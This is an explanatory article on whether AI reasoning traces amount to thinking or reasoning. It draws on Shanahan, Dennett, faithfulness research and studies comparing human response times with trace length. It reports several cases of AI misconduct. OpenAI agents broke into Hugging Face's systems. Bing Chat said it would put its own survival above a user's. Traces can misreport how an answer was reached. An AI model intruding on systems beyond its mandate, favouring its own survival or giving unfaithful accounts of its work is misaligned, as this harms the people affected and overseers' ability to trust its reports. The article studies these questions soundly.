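# Philosophers and Cognitive Scientists on Saying That AI Models Think and Reason

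## What is a reasoning trace, and why is its name disputed?

A reasoning trace is the text that some AI models write before they answer a question. These models are large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since late 2024, several companies have offered versions that may write pages of text before a one-line reply. The companies and many researchers call this "thinking" or "reasoning". Some philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists object that nobody has yet shown that these words apply.

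Reporters face a smaller version of this problem when they choose verbs to describe AI. On 23 September 2026, the editors of the Associated Press Stylebook, a usage guide for journalists, posted a reminder on the social platform X that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." They asked writers to avoid language that gives such systems human characteristics (Landymore, 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*). Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* quotes AP's alternative, which is to explain what a system does and how well, who built it and whom it could affect.

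AP's first guidance on covering AI, from August 2023, already warned against attributing human characteristics to AI or using gendered pronouns for it, according to Meir in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. In PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules*, Mignon Fogarty, who teaches usage under the name Grammar Girl, said nobody should write that a chatbot is excited to help, because it has no feelings or intentions. The rule takes some effort to follow, since the Stylebook itself describes AI agents much as one would describe an employee. Its May 2026 edition defines an "AI agent" as a system that acts autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, according to Roush (2026) in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*.

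Specialists at three AI companies thought the September post was too sweeping. Alan Rozenshtein, of Anthropic's technical staff, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and that people constantly use mental words "without literal commitment". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went further, writing that AIs clearly do think and that a definition of "think" is faulty if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize).

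All three work for firms that build these systems, which is a reason to weigh their arguments and ignore their job titles. Shevlin's argument would justify saying that AIs "think" even if none ever has, whereas Ball's rests on his view that they do think.

### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Given "The ship sailed into the", it might return 0.45 for "harbour", 0.2 for "port", 0.05 for "night", and very small numbers for everything else in its vocabulary. A surrounding program picks one of these tokens, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Repeating this produces a sentence, an essay or a computer program. A chatbot's reply is the continuation of a text that already contains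 the user's question.

A trace could change an answer because it is part of the text the model is continuing when it reaches the answer. The probabilities for "42" or "43" can shift with the preceding text, but this does not imply that they shift because of what the words in the trace mean.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts how people first got models to write traces by changing the prompt. In 2022, researchers found that a model made fewer mistakes on simple logic and arithmetic problems if the prompt included a few similar problems with full written solutions. Simply telling the model to "think step by step" also helped. The text that models wrote in response became known as a "chain of thought".

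Starting with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, developers trained models to write such text without the prompt. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, using the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model as an example. The developers collect many problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model generates several attempts, each consisting of a trace followed by an answer. The program checks the answer, and the developers then adjust the model's parameters to make attempts with correct answers more probable and those with wrong answers less probable.

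The trace is usually not graded. Suppose the problem is 14 × 15. One attempt runs "14 × 10 is 140, 14 × 5 is 70, so 210." Another runs "14 × 10 is 150, 14 × 5 is 60, so 210." The second contains two errors that cancel out, but it earns the same reward. Training of this kind favours traces that tend to come before right answers, so a trace's soundness matters only if it helps produce them.

Some developers have used other methods, such as paying people to write out solutions step by step, using the logs of conventional search algorithms as training text, or training a second model to score each step. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early version of R1, tended to mix English and Chinese in its traces, so the company added data and filtering to reduce this in the released R1. So when an R1 trace reads like a person working through a problem, that is partly because DeepSeek wanted the text to be readable.

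Most users of the leading commercial models never see the raw trace, though they may see a summary. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has withheld the trace since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. DeepSeek R1 shows the whole trace, which Kambhampati and colleagues observe often runs to pages even for simple problems. They insist on distinguishing traces from summaries, because a summary is written afterwards to teach or convince, like a person's account of how they solved a puzzle. They also set aside any commands that a model issues to outside software, such as a request to run a search, because these have effects in the world and therefore a meaning that anyone can check.

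Because of this secrecy, outsiders can study complete traces mainly in open models, which tend to be smaller. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine conceded that failures found in open models may not carry over to the newest commercial systems. The same limit would apply to reassuring findings.

### When a trace is faithful

Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately reports the process that produced the answer. A trace can contain correct reasoning and still be unfaithful, if the model reached its answer in another way.

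Someone asks a model for 25 × 16. It writes that 25 × 10 is 250, that 25 × 6 is 150, and that the sum is 400, then answers 400. Every line is true. But suppose "25 × 16 = 400" appeared so often in the training text that the network had stored the result and would have answered 400 whatever it wrote first. The trace would then be correct but unfaithful, because the written steps played no part in reaching the answer.

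A researcher could test for this by changing "150" to "140" in the trace and letting the model continue. If the answer becomes 390, the model was using the written sum. If it stays at 400, the answer probably came from somewhere else, though the model might also have noticed the error and silently corrected it, so a single test is suggestive at most. A wrong answer can also come with a faithful trace. If the model itself writes 140, adds it to 250 and answers 390, the trace may accurately show how it made the mistake.

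Faithfulness matters most to people who want to use traces as evidence. A teacher can read a pupil's working to see whether the pupil understood the method or guessed, but people can use a trace this way only if it is faithful. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people need the right answer "for the right reason" to trust these systems, and not only in fields like mathematics where they can check the result.

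### Mental words for machines

Shevlin's remark about speaking "without literal commitment" relates to a long discussion in philosophy. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physics. The second is to work from its design, as when a person expects an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. The third, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do whatever makes sense in light of them.

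People often treat gadgets as if they had beliefs. When a navigation app tells a family driving along a main road to turn left at the ticket barrier, someone might say that the phone thinks they are in the car park. This explains the odd instruction and predicts that the directions will stay wrong until the phone gets a better satellite signal. Nobody in the car supposes that the phone really has opinions. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, starts from this kind of everyday talk when he argues for caution about language models.

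Dennett argued from the method's success that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in many cases. Many philosophers accept the method but think belief takes more than this. The disagreement matters for AI because the intentional stance yields only a handful of such predictions about a phone with a faulty map, but a great many about a chatbot.

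In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) defends human-like descriptions of AI solely on the grounds that they help people predict what AIs will do. He discusses an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Some agents planned and others carried out the plans. Some sacrificed themselves for the group, and a few argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke argues that anyone who thinks of AIs as broadly human-like would expect all this, whereas anyone who thinks of them as mere programs needs a new explanation for each behaviour. He adds that one can say Amazon "wants" something without believing that the company has a mind. Explaining an event afterwards is easier than forecasting it, so his argument would be stronger with more forecasts behind it, although he claims that writers on his side of the debate anticipated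 cooperative, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009.

Columbia Journalism Review columnist Anika Collier Navaroli gave the opposite advice in response to the same incident. She worries that a headline about an AI that "went rogue" misplaces blame by drawing attention to the machine and away from the people who designed it and any flaws they built in. Her objection would hold even if the human-like description predicted the AI's behavior perfectly, because a description that predicts well can still mislead readers about who is responsible.

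Researchers' own labels raise another difficulty. In his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of what he called wishful mnemonics. Programmers would call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, or a data structure GOAL. In a passage reprinted by Quanta Magazine, McDermott says that such a programmer is, "until proven innocent", begging the question, and may mislead many people, most of all himself. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

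McDermott's complaint was about who has the burden of proof, and he did not claim that programs could never understand. When a passenger says that the phone thinks we are in the car park, she is predicting where the directions will go wrong, and the next junction will test this. But when a programmer names a loop UNDERSTAND, readers get a label where they expect an explanation, and nothing about how the loop runs can show that the label is wrong.

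Writers on AI have since applied the complaint to language models. In Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, Emily Bender and Nanna Inie quote McDermott and count "reasoning" and "chain of thought" among the misleading terms. Kambhampati and colleagues want their field to stop using "reasoning trace" and "thinking trace". McDermott's remedy, renaming UNDERSTAND as G0034, is harder to apply here than it was in 1976. The new name completely removed the suggestion of understanding because the rest of the program was plain code. A renamed trace would still suggest thinking, because it would still contain "hmm", "wait a minute" and "aha!".

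### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the quarrel over these words comes from running together three questions.

In an ordinary sense of the word, to reason is to reach a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. Whether a model does something like this to reach its answer depends on the network's computation, so a researcher could in principle find out without reading a trace.

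To find out whether the trace reports that process, someone has to compare the text with the computation, or at least alter the text and see what happens to the answer.

The right words for the process and for the text depend on the speaker's purpose as well as the evidence. An engineer predicting a system's next move and a reporter assigning responsibility for a break-in may have good reasons to choose different words.

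Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. In the 25 × 16 case, the model looked up a stored result but wrote out a multiplication, so it did not reason and the text misreported what it did. A different model might work through real intermediate steps inside the network and write nothing intelligible. The AP post combines a claim about what the systems do with a rule about wording, and an editor could withdraw the claim but keep the rule. Ball's reply is about the process, while Shevlin's is only about the words.

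None of the parties disputes that reasoning models get hard problems right. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946. Erdős had expected that the number of pairs of points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart would grow at most slightly faster than the number of points. Subbarao Kambhampati, the lead author of the paper against "reasoning traces", said of the result to Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model reasons as a human would, and that the company had released its chain of thought for anyone to read. OpenAI had actually released a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of the company's models.

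Success does not show how a system succeeded. In the 1990s a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of moves, although people had assumed that chess required thought. Unlike a won game, a finished proof is a series of steps, each following from those before it. Mathematicians can check every step without knowing how the network arrived at it, so checking the proof does not reveal how the network found it.

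## When does Shanahan think a model can be said to believe or reason?

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, released a week after ChatGPT, Shanahan (2022) urged people to look at how such systems work before using words like "believes" and "thinks" for them. The magazine Communications of the ACM published a revised version in February 2024. Shanahan argues that these systems often sound like people but work very differently, so the way they sound is a poor guide to which words fit. He thinks that they usually do not have beliefs, but he does not rule out that a system built on a language model could have beliefs or reason. He finds it harder to settle whether they reason, and he is cautious about that for different reasons.

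### What Bob can do and BOT cannot

Shanahan asks whether "knew" means the same thing when said of a person and of a chatbot. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she also asks BOT, a simple chatbot built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice could then reasonably say that both of them knew.

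Bob understands that a person has asked him something. He has known Alice for years, has a fair idea of what she already knows, and answers to tell her what she wants to find out. He can also check his answer by looking it up, asking someone better informed, or arguing it through. BOT consists of a trained network and a program that puts Alice's question into a script. The script starts with an introduction to a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI, followed by a couple of sample questions with answers, Alice's question, and a cue for the AI's next line. The network continues the script, and the program shows Alice the continuation.

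Shanahan insists on considering the trained network, which he calls the bare-bones model, separately from the whole system. It only returns probabilities for the next token. Even if it can be said to know which words tend to follow which, Shanahan argues, this is not knowledge of facts. Anyone who has heard the nursery rhyme knows that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody can know *that twinkle twinkle little*, because those words do not state anything. In the same way, giving "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is.

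The comparison shows that predicting a sentence differs from knowing a fact, but it leaves open whether a network good at predicting sentences about Rwanda contains anything better than word frequencies. Shanahan considers whether training has produced internal mechanisms that deserve a grander description. He answers that, whatever they are, the bare-bones model has nothing to check its words against. He is happy to say that the model stores knowledge as an encyclopedia does, without believing what it stores.

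Alice has probably never been to Burundi either, but she can hold second-hand beliefs about it because she can generally correct her beliefs when the world turns out otherwise. Shanahan requires this general ability, not a separate test for each belief. BOT lacks it because it can only exchange text with her. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but for BOT his answer is still no.

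On this view, whether a model has beliefs depends largely on what engineers build around it. In a follow-up, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) imagines telling a chatbot to check whether a pot across the room is full of water. A text-only chatbot cannot go over and look. He thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally in situations like this, where somebody finds something out and then acts differently, and he ranks systems by how close they come to doing so.

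A chatbot that consults Wikipedia can correct some of its statements. One that accepts pictures can also be right or wrong about what they show, though Shanahan warns that it may answer "dog" because the picture contains a kennel. A robot can act on what its sensors detect. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model proposed steps for clearing up a spill, such as finding a sponge, while a separate module judged which steps were feasible at that moment. Even here Shanahan advises caution, because the robot used language only for instructions and simple descriptions of its actions, and the model had not learned language by talking with people in a shared world.

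Commercial chatbots have since gained many of these abilities, and it is now common for them to search the web, read images and run programs. Shanahan's view has changed along with them. In a talk at University College London in May 2026, he was less resistant to saying that today's models have beliefs and felt less need to add qualifications, according to ChainCatcher's *Full text of the speech by Google's Chief Scientist Shanahan* (2026), a rough English transcript.

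### Squirgles and theorem provers

Shanahan accepts that a model's lack of contact with the world counts against its having beliefs but not against saying that it reasons, because whether an argument is valid does not depend on what it is about. If all squirgles are splonky, and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. A person can draw this conclusion without knowing what a squirgle is.

Shanahan worries about how the model reaches its conclusion. Given "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore", a model returns the words most likely to come next in human writing, and these happen to state the right conclusion. Longer problems work similarly if the prompt contains worked solutions, because the most likely continuation is then another worked solution. He compares this to completing a pattern of made-up words. After "brink, brank, brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy, spluffy",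 a model given "crick, crack" will probably continue with "cruck".

A model can get many arguments right by completing patterns, but a bad argument can look much like a good one. "All squirgles are splonky, Gilfred is splonky, so Gilfred is a squirgle" looks almost the same as the argument above, yet it is invalid because things other than squirgles may be splonky. A model that relies on how arguments look will sometimes write an invalid argument when it should have written a valid one.

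Shanahan contrasts this with a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions using rules of logic its programmers wrote into it. It can output "Gilfred is splonky" only once it has both premises and a rule that leads from them to the conclusion. Shanahan calls such output "faithful" to logic because the causal steps inside the program mirror the valid logical steps. Research on traces uses the word differently, since a trace can be a faithful report of an illogical process.

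He sees two ways to get the same assurance from language models. Engineers can put the models inside a program that enforces the logical structure. In *Large Language Models*, an online overview of his work, Shanahan describes such a system from a project led by Toni Creswell. It breaks a problem into steps and has language models solve each one independently. If a model has only been prompted, someone would have to reverse-engineer the network and find that a suitable mechanism had formed there during training. Until then, Shanahan recommends discretion in calling what models do "reasoning".

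That is a condition for fully trusting a model, and people normally require much less before they use the word "reasoning". A student who mixes up the two arguments about Gilfred has still reasoned, though badly, and there is no evidence that her brain contains a theorem prover. We can also trust a particular argument without looking inside the model, since a logician can check it line by line. But looking inside could show whether the network reached its conclusion through intermediate steps that depend on one another as the argument's steps do, which is close to what "reasoning" ordinarily means.

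Shanahan was also writing before developers began training models on problems with checkable answers. He does discuss an earlier kind of training, in which people rate a model's replies. He concludes that it makes only a slight difference, since the model now favours words that are both likely and to the raters' taste. Rewards for correct answers could take a model further from human writing, because they can favour text that no person would have written. "Mimicking" good arguments therefore describes a reasoning model less well than it described BOT. The model may still make invalid inferences, because these rewards don't penalise errors that cancel out, like those in the 14 × 15 example.

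### What researchers have found inside models

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to the investigation Shanahan asked for. The researchers gave models a few worked examples, much as in the prompting he discussed, and studied how the models carried out deductions of several steps. They intervened on the network to find which attention heads, the parts that bring information from earlier tokens to bear on the current one, affected the deductions. The early and middle layers retrieved facts and rules, and the higher layers combined them. Switching these heads off lowered performance much more than switching off random heads, both on tests of deduction and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

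The result partly meets Shanahan's condition. A network that retrieves "all squirgles are splonky" and "Gilfred is a squirgle", and then combines them, is doing roughly what the argument requires. But removing these heads would harm performance even if they sometimes applied a rule backwards, so the harm doesn't show that they reason validly. To meet the condition in full, researchers would have to show how the higher layers combine a fact with a rule, and that they do it validly whatever the subject. The drop on MMLU also suggests that these heads do more than deduction, since much of that exam tests knowledge.

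Earlier work gives a reason to think that an argument's subject may make a difference. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) examined syllogisms, short arguments from two premises, and found a mechanism that works across different subjects, but also found that other attention heads, which encode common sense about the world, interfere with it. Such a model could wrongly accept an argument like "All mammals breathe air, whales breathe air, so whales are mammals", because the conclusion is true even though it does not follow. People make this mistake too, so the finding is better evidence that models are not theorem provers than that they do not reason.

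Shanahan seems to accept a lower standard than the theorem-prover one for the related word "understand". In his 2026 talk, as ChainCatcher reports it, he described how Anthropic's researchers had traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum at around 90, while another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. Although schools do not teach addition this way, Shanahan thought that finding a working method underneath made it more reasonable to say that the model really understands. He ran out of time to discuss "reasoning" and left it as an exercise. By the same standard, finding a strange but effective mechanism for deduction would make it more reasonable to say that a model reasons.

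### "Just" predicting the next token

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) object to Shanahan's reminders of what models "really" do. They take him to be reducing models to token prediction and ask why anyone would stop there, since at a lower level the machine only does arithmetic on long lists of numbers. They argue that it is a token predictor because engineers optimised it to predict tokens. But engineers then optimise it to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning it becomes an answerer of questions.

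They argue that language models are like Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after its makers added colours and moulds for children. They contrast Play-Doh with WD-40, which many people use as a lubricant. The company designed WD-40 to displace water and seems to have changed the basic formula little since, so on this view it is still only a water displacer.

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that "just token prediction" explains too little. If one system is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both predict tokens. Token prediction therefore cannot explain why the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't give useful advice on whisking an egg. Explaining that requires describing what each network has learned about how words and sentences fit together. They see a parallel in biology, where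 attempts to explain evolution entirely through genes missed what happens at the level of whole genomes and organisms.

Their argument about function applies even more clearly to reasoning models, whose developers reward them for solving problems, and it would justify calling these models problem solvers. But a model's function does not tell us whether it reasons. A printed multiplication table and a pocket calculator both have the function of giving the products of numbers, though only the calculator calculates them.

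Shanahan replied in November 2024 that he had never meant to take a reductionist position. He regretted writing that many tasks that require intelligence in humans "can be reduced to" next-token prediction, and said "cast as" would have been better. He follows the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in asking how people use a word, and has little interest in metaphysical claims about what belief is. When he writes that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what a chatbot says, even when it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing.

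The reply is consistent with the original preprint, where a footnote already explained that "really" concerns whether we still want to use a word once we know more about how the thing it describes works. But Shanahan also wrote in the preprint that the internal mechanisms of a bare-bones model cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. That claim is about the network, so Shanahan cannot defend it by appealing to how people use "belief."

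### Playing a careful solver

Avoiding every mental word makes prose clumsy, and Shanahan does not recommend it. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023; final version in *Nature*, November 2023) offer a way to keep such words without taking them literally, which is to treat a chatbot's human-like statements as those of a character. They describe the model, together with the program that draws tokens from it, as a simulator that can produce a vast range of characters because its training text includes novels, film scripts and interviews. A character may be frightened or in love, but the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own.

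In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his if it had to. Science fiction has many machines that turn on people to save themselves, so such a reply is a likely continuation once a conversation heads in that direction. The same explanation applies to a chatbot that appears to fear being shut down, and Shanahan and colleagues see no need to suppose that anything is afraid. They add that this should not be too reassuring, because a system with access to email or a bank account can do real harm while playing a part.

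The simulator keeps many possible characters open at once, unlike an actor who has studied a part. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would choose an object, such as a teapot, and answer accordingly. The chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without choosing an object, and each answer rules out more objects. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot may name a teapot. If the user then regenerates the reply, it may name a saucepan, which also fits all the earlier answers.

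A reasoning model could play this game differently. Shanahan and colleagues point out in a footnote that a chatbot could record a specific object in a monologue hidden from the user. A reasoning model's trace is a natural place for this. If the model writes "teapot" in its trace before the first question, and the program keeps the trace available for the rest of the game, the later answers can all depend on that word. Regenerating the last reply should then produce a teapot again. The model is still continuing a text, but the object is fixed from the start, as it would be with a human player.

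Suppose that a trace includes the words "wait, let me check", which suggest a solver who has felt a doubt. Role play explains this well, since people often write such things when they work through a problem, and a model playing a careful solver will write them too, whether or not there is any doubt behind them. But the words also imply that a check will follow, and the model may or may not do one. Suppose the line above gives 17 × 6 as 112. If the model then writes that 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, gets 102 and uses 102 from then on, it has checked the line and corrected it. If it writes "yes, that's right" and carries on with 112, it has only played the part of a careful solver.

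A single case may not be enough to tell a real check from text that only looks like one. A model that writes "yes, that's right" after every line will be correct whenever the line is, but a real check gives a different result when the line contains an error. How often the words in traces function as real checks is an open question, and the computer scientist William Merrill told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful at all.

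In his 2026 talk, Shanahan observed that playing a role eventually differs from doing what the role involves. A chatbot from 2023 could talk like a shopping assistant but could not place an order, just as an actor who plays a surgeon cannot take out an appendix. A proof is different because it consists of text, which a model can produce. An actor who plays a mathematician and writes a correct proof on the blackboard has given a proof, even if he learned it from the script. If there was no script, and nobody had proved the theorem before, then something in the performer must have picked out valid steps from a far larger number of invalid ones, and calling this role play does not explain how.

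When a model writes a new and correct proof, that is evidence that it can solve problems, whatever character it was playing. The proof is much weaker evidence that the model was checking its work when it wrote "wait, let me check". The argument may have been fixed before those words appeared, in which case they contributed nothing to it.

Shanahan and colleagues were unsure how far their framing extends. They were writing about models that had not undergone reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, and they warned that such training might start to break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters. Reasoning models undergo a great deal of it. If a model solves the same problems whether its prompt casts it as a professor or a pirate, the ability belongs to the simulator, and researchers should look for reasoning there.

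## If language and thought are separate in the brain, do reasoning models think?

Listeners assume that fluent speech comes from a thinking person. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* that this assumption misleads people about AI. The group, which includes linguists and neuroscientists, posted a first version of the paper in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out.

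They distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. It lets English speakers recognize that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and use "are" in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" even though the noun nearest the verb is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, for example to make a request or argue a point. It draws on abilities that are not specific to language, including reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. "My sister is an only child" is grammatical but contradicts itself, which is a failure of functional competence.

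### The evidence from the brain

The evidence that language and thought are separate in the brain comes from studies of people. Functional MRI, which measures activity across the brain during a task, has found a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that responds when people hear, read or produce sentences. The same areas do not respond reliably when people do arithmetic, reason logically or work out what someone else believes.

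Stroke patients provide further evidence that language and thought are separate. People with global aphasia have lost almost all ability to produce or understand language, but some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect, which shows that thought can survive without language. The brain scans are more directly relevant to the opposite case, a chatbot that writes well but reasons badly, because if the brain uses different areas for the two abilities, a system might have either one alone.

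Some neuroscientists dispute this view. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that critics think the research relies too heavily on functional MRI, or doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated at all.

Another objection is that language and reasoning can be separate in an adult brain without having developed separately. The patients had used language for years before their strokes, and it may have helped to build the reasoning that survived, much as a cyclist who learned with stabilisers can now ride without them. Mahowald and colleagues themselves accept that a learner can pick up a great deal of knowledge and reasoning from language. Models learn mostly from text, and evidence from adult brains cannot show whether a system trained that way could learn to reason.

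### Two fallacies and a dated verdict

Mahowald and colleagues describe two common mistakes. One is to infer good thinking from good language, as people did in the 1960s with Eliza, a very simple chatbot. The other is to infer bad language from bad thinking, as when critics conclude from a model's failures of common sense that linguists can learn nothing about language from it. These are logically the same mistake, because if good language guaranteed good thought, bad thought would guarantee bad language. A model that writes flawless English but says that someone's sister is an only child is a counterexample to both.

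They judged that models up to GPT-4 had close to human-level formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Training on more text had greatly improved the models' grammar but improved their reasoning less consistently. They concluded that learning to predict the next word is enough for formal competence but not necessarily for functional competence.

That verdict no longer describes what models can do. Reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, as Quanta Magazine recounts. The claim about training has held up better. Developers got these results by supplementing next-word prediction with rewards for correct answers, and Mahowald and colleagues had already noticed companies moving from relying on scale to more specialised training.

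Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT and one of the paper's authors, says in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* that neural networks were already good at perception and language, but until recently she expected ones that could reason to be a long way off. Then reasoning models appeared and did much better at mathematics and programming. She could change her forecast and still hold that language and thought are distinct, since a network can have both abilities.

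### Is there a similar division inside models?

Mahowald and colleagues suggested that to use language as people do, a model might need separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence. Engineers could build in this separation, or it could emerge during training.

Hanna and colleagues looked for an emergent division between formal and functional tasks in five models, using five tasks of each kind. A formal task might be to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". For each task, they searched for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task even when researchers disable the rest.

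The circuits for formal tasks shared few parts with those for functional tasks, as one would expect if the two were separate. But the formal circuits also shared few parts with one another, whereas the brain's language network handles many aspects of language together. The researchers then tested whether a circuit found for one task could do another. This test did show a division, since both formal and functional circuits did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type.

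So the functions of these models' circuits are divided somewhat like the brain's, but the models have no single language area. We can conclude little from this about whether they think, because nobody has shown that a system must be arranged like a human brain to reason, and a model could have a clearly separate language area and still reason badly.

### Timing people and counting tokens

Another approach is to compare how much effort people and models spend on the same problems. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (*PNAS*, November 2025), Andrea de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem. These included arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and the ARC challenge, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid.

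The researchers timed the people to the millisecond. For the models, they counted the tokens in the trace, because a model's speed depends heavily on its hardware. The network runs once for each token, so the count is a rough measure of the model's computation, regardless of what the tokens mean.

For DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between trace length and human response time was 0.57 within a task and 0.97 across tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that response time rises in an exact straight line with trace length, and 0 would mean no linear trend. At 0.57, trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's response times within a task.

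The 0.97 comes from only seven averages, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Both people and models spent the least effort on arithmetic and the most on the ARC puzzles, which few people would find surprising. Comparing problems of the same type is therefore the more interesting test.

De Varda told MIT News that the models' real computation probably happens in "an abstract, non-linguistic representation space", and that their reasoning traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. He compares this with people, who on Fedorenko's account do not think in language either. Errors in a trace are only indirect evidence that the computation happens outside language, since a flawed trace can still contain an intermediate result that the model needs.

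### Is trace length just a habit?

*PNAS* published three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. One of them, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026), argues that the match may be a by-product of training. If the training examples paired harder problems with longer solutions, a model could reproduce that pattern without needing the extra text.

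They ran an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, on six of the tasks with different settings for how much it should reason, including one that removed the trace. Its accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as two-digit numbers, though people took longer over the two-digit sums.

If a model does just as well without a trace, it did not need the trace for those problems. But the problems may have been too easy to show whether a trace helps with harder ones. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the same six tasks, DeepSeek-R1 and the company's ordinary chatbot, V3, both solved every syllogism and every problem in a second set of logic questions.

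De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that trace length follows known sources of difficulty in arithmetic. To test this further, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, ran gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version at low, medium and high effort. The match with human times was almost identical at all three settings, which they took as a sign that it is a stable result of training.

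However, the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote, and made practically no difference on arithmetic. Hu and Wang say in their methods section that an unchanged match would be uninformative in that case. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. The weak effect of the effort setting may also be a problem for Vankov and colleagues' comparison of low, medium and high effort, which used the same model, but it does not affect their test without a trace.

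Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more informative. They compared sums that differed in one respect, such as whether they involved carrying or had a third number to add. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, though these were 16 comparisons repeated at three nearly identical settings. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits, but not when they were in words, and gpt-oss-120b's trace lengths followed the same pattern. This pattern is unlikely in a model that was merely wordy, but it might appear in one that had learned from people's written solutions, if people tend to spell out the carrying when they work in digits.

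### What happens when models copy traces

Hu, Peng and colleagues tested more directly whether training on long solutions to hard problems is enough to produce the match with human times. They used six smaller models that DeepSeek had made by training existing ones to copy R1's traces, a method called distillation. R1's average correlation within tasks was 0.64 in this study, while the copies averaged 0.34.

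Hu and colleagues conclude that the human-like pattern comes from rewards and that imitation does not pass it on. But they also found that the ordinary chat versions of the same six models averaged 0.53 when told to think step by step, which makes this conclusion less clear. Much of the match seems to be there without reasoning training, and copying traces damages it. Ordinary models learn largely from human writing, where harder problems tend to get longer explanations, so Vankov and colleagues' suspicion may be partly right.

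Hu and colleagues also report that the copies write about 2.44 times as much as the ordinary versions, whatever the problem. This cannot explain the drop in correlation, because they used logarithms of trace length, and multiplying every length by the same number doesn't change the correlation. The relative lengths of the traces for different problems must also have changed.

Mazes allow a stricter test, because researchers can calculate how much computation each one requires. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models from scratch on the logs of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. When they gave the models trivial mazes with no walls, the models often wrote very long traces and sometimes never reached a solution. On unfamiliar kinds of maze, trace length only loosely matched the computation A* needed, and the match was closer on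 mazes similar to those in training.

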